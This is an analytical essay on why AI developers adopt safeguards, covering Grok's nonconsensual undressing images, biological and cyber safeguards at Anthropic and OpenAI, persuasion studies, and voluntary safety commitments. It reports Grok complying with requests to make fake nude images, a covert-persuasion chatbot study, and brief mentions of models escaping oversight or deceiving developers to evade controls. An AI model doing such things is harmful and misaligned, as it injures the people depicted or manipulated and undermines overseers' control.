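The Reuters reporters gave the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused them all. The test took place after the scandal had begun, so these companies might have tightened their rules in response. But evidence of a difference predates the scandal. When xAI launched Grok in 2023, it advertised that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". OpenAI blocked unauthorised videos of living people on Sora 2 from its first day.

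Not all other developers were as careful from the start. Microsoft changed its image generator in January 2024 only after fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift spread across X. It acted for one of the most famous women in the world, but the change presumably protected everyone else too.

The potential victims were the same whichever company's tool a person used, and the American companies faced largely the same laws, so neither harm nor law can explain why Grok complied and the others refused. The technical difficulty of filtering can't explain it either. *Grok'd*, a study of requests to Grok by the Centre for Information Resilience, found that more than half of the requests it collected were similar or repeated, and concluded that fairly simple moderation could quickly have reduced the abuse. The remaining possible explanations are the owner's beliefs, the business model and the brand.

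Musk's beliefs are the most visible. He at first laughed at the undressed images, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. When the British prime minister raised the possibility of banning X, Musk accused the government of wanting an excuse for censorship. Virginia's complaint quotes xAI's instructions to Grok, which told it to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would make sense if Musk considered most safeguards a form of censorship.

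The business explanation fits the same facts. Grok trailed ChatGPT and Gemini, and a trailing company can attract customers by offering what the leaders refuse. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy" mode for sexual images and videos, which Oregon says was part of an effort to distinguish Grok from its competitors. Musk publicly praised X's user growth while the images were spreading.

The way xAI retreated suggests that money mattered more than principle by then. Within three weeks, it restricted the tool on the public account, where the images caused the most trouble with governments. It left much of the tool running in its own app, where fewer people could see the results, and charged for access. An owner defending free expression whatever the consequences would have left the tool alone and accepted the bans. Musk's beliefs may still explain why xAI chose to compete this way.

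Concern for reputation probably explains more about the companies that refused. Google and Meta sell advertising to companies that don't want their names near sexual abuse, and OpenAI wants schools and employers as customers. xAI had less of a reputation to lose, at least until SpaceX prepared to sell shares. In January, xAI answered reporters' questions with the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". In November, SpaceX published a long statement saying that protecting children was "non-negotiable". New shareholders could explain the change in tone, but so could the lawsuits two states filed the same day.

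Apple and Google prohibit apps that make such images, and both had removed smaller "nudify" apps from their stores. In January, 28 women's groups and other campaigning organisations asked them to remove Grok and X as well. According to Engadget, neither company did so or replied to its questions. Removing a general-purpose chatbot with millions of users is a much bigger step than removing a single-purpose app. But Google was refusing to undress people through Gemini while distributing a rival's app that would do it. That is easier to explain if Google's refusal was meant to protect its own brand rather than the people in the photographs.

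## Safeguards against biological and cyber attack, whose victims are not organised

Safeguards against biological and cyber attack are the hardest to explain by pressure on AI developers. The people who would die in a future biological attack can't identify themselves and complain, as the women whom Grok undressed in fake images could, because nobody knows who they are. They have no lawyer or association, and each faces so small a risk that, on Olson's reasoning, none would contribute to reducing it. If developers protected only people who could put pressure on them, they would do very little about such attacks. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have turned away paying customers, held back a finished model and paused training, largely to prevent disasters that haven't happened.

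Both companies choose these protections under a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and which protections it applies once a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), this was well before its models approached the abilities the framework describes.

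### Biological safeguards since May 2025

Anthropic's rules require stricter protections for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it didn't know whether the model could give that much help. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied the protections anyway, because it couldn't rule out the need for them and wanted practice in running them.

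The main protection is a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's replies and block a narrow range of information useful for weapons. At first they covered only biological weapons. They need what Anthropic calls a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic therefore exempts some organisations after checking that they are legitimate and have basic security.

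OpenAI did much the same two months later. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said it wasn't "acceptable to wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding on safeguards. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and run code. It was the first model the company treated as highly capable in biology. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI safety researcher Keren Gu said the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had activated the safeguards anyway. The model refuses requests that might help someone make a weapon, and OpenAI's software flags suspicious ones for expert review. OpenAI also withholds practical laboratory detail from ordinary users who ask about legitimate subjects such as virology and genetic engineering.

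### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to sell a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The developer Simon Willison, who had no stake in the decision, wrote that the restriction sounded necessary.

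Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. If a classifier detects a request about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of the filters. Another filter on Fable 5 screens for attempts to copy its abilities into a rival's model, which protects Anthropic's business as well as the public.

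Anthropic reported that the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most users would rarely have noticed them. But a biologist could hardly use the new model for work, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic also warns on its help pages that people who work in cybersecurity should expect frequent rerouting.

In August Anthropic reduced the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85%. Most of the requests it stopped rerouting were everyday questions about health and education. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, although Anthropic regards biology and medicine as the fields where AI can do the most good. These fields also have rich customers, and Anthropic has since opened a programme that gives vetted life scientists looser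 limits.

Anthropic also began storing all conversations with these models for 30 days to help detect misuse. Some professional testers responded by withholding their private test questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI.

Keeping Mythos Preview off the market may have cost Anthropic less than it seems, because the company was short of computing capacity. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it once capacity allowed. Mythos Preview was priced at two and a half times as much as Fable 5, so Anthropic might have struggled to offer it to the whole public in April. The blocked biology requests are better evidence of a sacrifice, because Anthropic already had Fable 5 running and chose not to let biologists use it.

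OpenAI's most disruptive measures came in the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI also couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the highest level of cyber ability in its framework. It reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. It said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. These measures are weaker evidence of foresight than the biological safeguards, because they partly followed a real break-in.

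### Expected harm and the founders' fears

Both companies justify these limits mainly by how bad an attack could be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI adds that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Anthropic says it blocked nearly all biology on Fable 5 because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

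Expected harm can justify an expensive safeguard even when an attack is unlikely. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and an attack would do $200 billion of damage. The safeguard is worth its cost to society if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by at least one in 2,000. A company that counted only its own losses might not find it worth the cost, since a court might never hold the company liable and the company can't lose more than it owns. A company concerned only with profit would therefore choose weaker safeguards than one concerned with harm.

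The founders' beliefs about catastrophic risks could explain AI companies' early rules about engineered viruses. In early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, though he thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose.

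This explanation fits one risk in OpenAI's framework especially well. Alongside biological, chemical and cyber attack, OpenAI tracks whether its models could speed up AI research enough to escape human oversight. If a generation of progress took a fifth as long as it did in 2024, and that pace lasted several months, OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. No customer had suffered from such a speed-up and no plaintiff could sue over it, but AI researchers had worried about it for decades.

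For the biological safeguards, only an outside estimate of the danger can separate belief from harm.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best such estimate for the models of 2025 comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory to work alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The rest had the internet without AI.

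Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The result can't be due to successful safeguards, because the models ran without their safety classifiers. They included Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had introduced its protections a month before the trial began. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed. They overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them. Developers who relied on similar judgments would have overestimated the danger too.

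But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Expected harm varies widely across that range. Suppose that without AI there were a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a novice killing 100,000 people with a virus, or 100 expected deaths a year. If the chance of an attack rose in proportion to success in the laboratory, the central estimate would mean about 40 more expected deaths a year, the top of the range about 160 more, and the bottom 26 fewer. Nobody knows the starting probability, and real attackers would also have to obtain the materials and equipment that the trial provided. The trial makes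 the most alarming estimates for mid-2025 models look unlikely, but it doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to take precautions, which they had to decide on months before the results existed.

The newer models are much more capable. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help. In one of its tests, models of this class outperformed specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The company had also widened its concern from novices to well-funded groups with trained scientists, who could use such advice better than the students in the Massachusetts laboratory.

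The case for biological safeguards is therefore stronger in 2026 than it was when Anthropic and OpenAI introduced them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst newer models could do. Their trial also showed that a model can do well on written biology tests without helping a beginner much in the lab. A similar trial with current models would therefore be more informative than another test of the models alone.

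There is less room for doubt about cyberattacks. Mythos Preview found real flaws in software already in use, and maintainers confirmed several by fixing them. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide. Developers could see that a model with these skills could make cybercrime worse without holding any special beliefs.

### Powerful parties behind the limits

A defender of the pressure explanation could reply that the victims have powerful allies. Protecting the public from epidemics and foreign hackers is a large part of governments' work, and national security agencies have far more power over an AI company than any music publisher has. Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview's abilities with US officials when it announced the restricted release. OpenAI works on biological risk with the American and British governments' AI testing institutes and with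 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

The US government used its power over AI developers in June 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic couldn't restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. A developer that saw this would have good reason to keep its safeguards strict, whatever its founders believed.

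The order of events limits how much this can explain. Fable 5 already had its filters when the government intervened, and Anthropic had introduced its biological protections a year before that. The developers might have been trying to pre-empt intervention, because governments had been asking them about biological and cyber risks since 2023. But in Maxwell and colleagues' model of pre-emption in the chemical industry, companies do just enough to prevent intervention. Blocking almost all biology requests, including questions about ordinary medical results, seems like more than officials would have required, and the government intervened anyway.

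Stakeholder pressure explains the cyber safeguards better than the biological ones, because many of the likely victims of a cyberattack are powerful. Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among the first to get Mythos Preview, partly for free, while hospitals and schools had to wait for the benefits to reach them. Anthropic had a good reason to start with these companies even if it cared only about harm, since repairing a flaw in a widely used operating system protects all its users. But the companies are also customers and suppliers that Anthropic wouldn't want to endanger.

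A smaller lobby of experts speaks for people at risk from biological attack. Anthropic consulted SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on how attackers might misuse its models. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on biological as well as nuclear weapons, called OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT Agent a significant step. Such groups resemble the campaigners in Wilson's entrepreneurial politics. They can supply arguments and publicity, but they can't sue over deaths that haven't happened.

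Developers' own employees have more direct power, because few people can do their jobs and rivals are eager to hire them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Altman, and he was back within days. Staff can therefore force a decision on an AI company, although here they used their power to reinstate a chief executive, not to demand a safeguard. Employees who fear engineered pandemics may have a less visible influence, since a company that wants to recruit and keep them has to take the danger seriously. In that case, the pressure and belief explanations overlap, because the pressure comes from the employees' beliefs.

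Investors and insurers would also lose money if someone traced a catastrophe to a company's model. Anthropic and OpenAI don't cite pressure from either group when they explain their biological safeguards, though companies rarely advertise such pressure. The safeguards could also cost investors money, because drug companies that can't use Fable 5 may take their business elsewhere. Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

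If all of these parties count as part of the victims' power, the pressure explanation becomes impossible to refute, since almost any group has some official or employee who cares about it. A fairer reading is that government pressure has helped to keep the safeguards strict since mid-2026, while the harm and developers' beliefs better explain why they introduced the biological ones. Researchers could test this by comparing American developers whose founders feared different things, because the same agencies have power over all of them.

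### Persuasion and the choice of risks

If harm alone guided developers, their frameworks should cover any ability that could do enough damage. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. Its original framework had assigned the highest risk level to models that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to a severe harm that people couldn't have caused with the tools of 2021. The effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and researchers must be able to measure the relevant ability. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions from society as a whole. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including restricting political campaigning with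 its products and investigating covert influence operations.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing and argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI still had to respond itself, even though society needed to respond too.

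Researchers have since shown that persuasion can be measured. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants how far they agreed with a policy before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI model. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

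The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human writing speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 participants. Overall, the models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok the least.

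Hidden persuasion is much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views on a universal basic income. After eight weeks it had moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about as much as campaign advertisements change opinions of a candidate. A single openly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect, but people would have to agree to it, which limits its use for propaganda. Hidden persuasion, despite its small effect, could still matter in a close election if one company's chatbot used it on millions of voters.

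None of these experiments shows that AI persuasion could kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so they don't refute OpenAI's decision by its own criteria. But they show that evidence of what a model can do isn't enough to get a risk onto the list. OpenAI dropped persuasion, where researchers have measured large effects, and continued to track biology, where they found no significant effect on novices' laboratory work in 2025. The difference makes sense if OpenAI cares mostly about the worst case. It also fits the cost explanation, because a biology filter inconveniences a minority of users, while a model that couldn't persuade anyone would be worse at explaining and advising, which is most of what people use it for.

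Measuring harm in deaths and dollars also leaves out a manipulated election that causes no deaths or financial losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a similar problem. Its examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides probably wouldn't qualify, although an attack that killed 60 people would. OpenAI has other rules for suicide, but they don't require it to hold back a model until its safeguards are good enough.

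| Risk | OpenAI's voluntary framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's framework for legal compliance, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three levels of danger |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research, partly because the necessary information is classified | Covered by the same levels, but with less emphasis |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Three levels |
| AI beyond human control | Self-improvement tracked, other forms under research | Three levels, mostly provisional |
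| Persuasion or manipulation | Removed | Included, with no levels |

The law explains the return of manipulation. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists manipulation as a risk they must assess. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for practices that go beyond the law, and it has not announced that persuasion will return to that framework. In the legal document, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI sets no level of persuasive ability at which it would have to add safeguards or delay a release.

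## Which voluntary AI safety commitments companies made and kept

OpenAI could drop persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it had written the framework itself. A public promise to a government should be harder to abandon, and AI companies have made several since 2023. If pressure explains how companies behave, they should have kept the promises that outsiders could check and enforce, and neglected the rest.

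### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple became the 16th in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. The White House set no penalty for breaking them and created no way to monitor them.

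Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. For example, they split the promise of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its dangers) into three indicators: whether the company did this itself, whether it used outsiders, and whether the tests covered every risk on the White House's list. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

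The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The last two columns of this table are the report author's own classification, and some of the entries are debatable. Wang and colleagues don't sort the commitments by who benefits.

| Commitment | Average score | Who mainly benefits | Can they check and complain? |
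|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made sound and images | 92% | People who might be fooled or imitated | Yes, with the right tool |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% | Customers, researchers and journalists | Yes, by reading the reports |
| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 55% | The public, especially children | Hardly |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Other developers and governments | Yes, though the public can't |
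| Test models for dangers | 35% | Everyone | Only if the company publishes the tests |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Everyone | Hardly |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Security researchers and users | Yes, researchers can see whether there is a reward |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | The company, and anyone at risk from a stolen model | No |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run it. The study gives two averages for protecting them because it scores the software company Palantir at zero in the text and 100% in the results table. The 92% score for marking AI-made content is also misleading, because half the companies made no audio or image models and most of those passed without having to do anything. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

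If marking is scored at 84%, the four commitments whose beneficiaries can check them average about 59%, and the other four about 37%. This gap is consistent with the pressure explanation, but the scoring method alone could also produce it, because a company that guards its weights well and says nothing about it scores zero. Companies have a strong reason to guard their most valuable property, so many of the zeros probably reflect secrecy rather than broken promises.

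Comparing indicators within one commitment avoids some of this problem. All 16 companies published what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Both indicators depend on publication, so secrecy about internal practices can't fully explain the difference. The difference fits the cost explanation, because describing what a model can do helps to sell it, while a safety evaluation may put customers off.

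Other results count against a simple version of the pressure explanation. Nine companies shared information about risks with other companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government, even though the government had asked for the promise and was far more powerful than the other companies. Eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, even though researchers could easily see that they offered none. Being able to check a promise seems to do little good without a way to penalize the company for breaking it.

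Some of the promises were too vague to break. The White House hadn't said how much companies had to do, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step. Meta got the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The companies that signed first also scored higher than those that signed in September 2023, at 69% compared with 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before 2023 or for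 companies that never signed.

### The Seoul commitments and the latest scorecard

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Some had also signed the White House commitments, and the new signatories included companies from outside the United States, such as France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). All 16 promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, so anyone can check whether each company did so on time.

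The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covers seven of the signatories. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai had not. Failing to publish lowered those two companies' grades, but nobody could penalise them for it. The other five also had legal reasons to keep working on their frameworks, and the institute notes that they published fuller versions as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

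For the scorecard, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts relied mostly on what companies disclose, so the grades share some of the bias of the White House scores.

The grades also reflect a view of which harms matter, because the overall grade is an average of six areas and only one concerns current harms. A company could therefore raise its grade considerably without doing more to protect suicidal users or women depicted in fake nude pictures. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its measures probably understate current harm. It did give xAI an F in that area, and its reviewers cited the sexual images that Grok made.

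Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their models openly, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may excuse some of Mistral's low marks, but a developer of open models can still publish a safety framework.

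### Promises to pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A promise to stop work is among the most expensive a developer can make, and Anthropic dropped this one from its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The new version recommends measures for the whole industry, but the Future of Life Institute says Anthropic doesn't commit to following them if other developers don't.

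Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is serious, because if only the most careful company pauses, a less careful one may release an equally dangerous model a few months later. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a safety promise doesn't protect anyone if it lapses when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage.

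*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Many now expect it to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. Four months later, Anthropic refused to let most biologists use Claude Fable 5 for their work, which suggests that expectation is too pessimistic.

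Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the pause with a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps all three. These measures could give outsiders more information about Anthropic's decisions, but they don't commit the company to any particular one.

Other developers have weakened such promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind effectively voided its pause commitments and that Meta retreated from its own. OpenAI had already made some safeguards depend on what competitors do. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that without regulators, no company can slow down alone. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but only if leading companies in several countries, including China,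 stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

Competition and cost explain this retreat well. So does the fact that nobody could enforce the promises, which gave no one the right to demand a pause even though it would protect nearly everyone.

The companies' limits on military use are a clearer test of whether safeguards follow power. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military applications, according to the Future of Life Institute. The buyers are governments, while many of the people at risk are foreigners who can't vote in those countries and would find it hard to sue. Yet Anthropic didn't simply give way to a powerful stakeholder. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

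Those two limits protect some people better than others, as the ban on domestic surveillance protects Americans. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its model and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the model, but that its use wouldn't have broken the company's rules because a human made the final decision.

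### The EU code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral as signatories. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have taken no public position.

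The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a chapter for copyright owners but none for people in fake nude pictures or suicidal users. This could reflect copyright owners' power, but the chapter also follows the law, since the AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy.

xAI did the opposite of what the pressure explanation predicts when it accepted the chapter that protects the general public and rejected the one that protects organised claimants. It may have given up little by signing the safety chapter, since the law behind it applied anyway. The signature also didn't stop xAI from adding Grok's edit button a few months later. The institute's reviewers called the danger thresholds in xAI's own framework "effectively non-binding", because no procedure connects them to decisions about releasing a model.

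### What incident databases record

Most of these commitments concern dangers that haven't yet caused a disaster, whereas incident databases record harm that has happened or nearly happened. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports that people submit, and the OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in the news. Their entries include deepfake fraud, fake nude pictures, wrongful arrests, self-driving car crashes and harmful chatbot conversations. Only two of the eight White House commitments deal mainly with such harms: marking AI-made content, and research on risks to society, including risks to children. The Seoul frameworks cover only severe risks.

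Companies should not simply match their safeguards to the number of database entries, because the databases over-represent whatever journalists report. Suppose one harm happens 1,000 times a year and the press covers one case in 20, while another happens 10,000 times a year and the press covers one case in 1,000. A database would contain 50 cases of the first and ten of the second, so the first would look five times as common when it is only a tenth as common.

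Journalists are more likely to report a harm if it is new, has a famous victim or has led to a lawsuit. Harm from a conversation with a chatbot goes unreported if the person tells nobody about it. Databases may also count an event with many victims as one incident, so the images Grok made undressing thousands of women could count the same as one wrongful arrest.

This bias complicates any test of the five explanations. Publicity is a form of stakeholder power, so the number of entries measures the victims' power as well as the harm. If researchers found that safeguards closely followed the databases, they could mistake a response to publicity for a response to harm.

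### State laws and the White House Accord

State laws have begun to turn some of the promises into legal duties. GovAI says the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so a promise can influence the law even if the company later abandons it. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks. Less than two months after that requirement began, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that requiring a framework doesn't prevent a company from weakening it.

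Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and, from 1 January 2027, within 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

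The Future of Life Institute lists four kinds of critical incident: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A user's suicide or large numbers of fake nude images would probably not count. The reports will therefore do little to correct how the databases represent the harms that ordinary people suffer most often.

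Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

In the latest voluntary federal agreement, signed in September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made commitments to President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not this accord. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some after meeting the administration's AI task force, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

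| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

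These promises are easier to check than those of 2023 because each has a date. But they mostly concern procedure, like the Responsible Care codes, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

The companies have some reason to keep their commitments. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding, and the government had already used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. If the companies hope to avoid binding rules, the theory of pre-emption predicts that they will do just enough to satisfy the administration, which could leave out harms the administration isn't interested in.

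OpenAI had earlier made a promise that officials could enforce. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that let it restructure its business, on the condition that within a year it add a director to its controlling nonprofit who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of OpenAI, says the company met the requirement about six weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The site complains that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are now independent in this sense. OpenAI kept a specific, enforceable promise but did no more than it required. Adding one director is a small change, however, so this doesn't show that the company would have kept an enforceable promise to pause.

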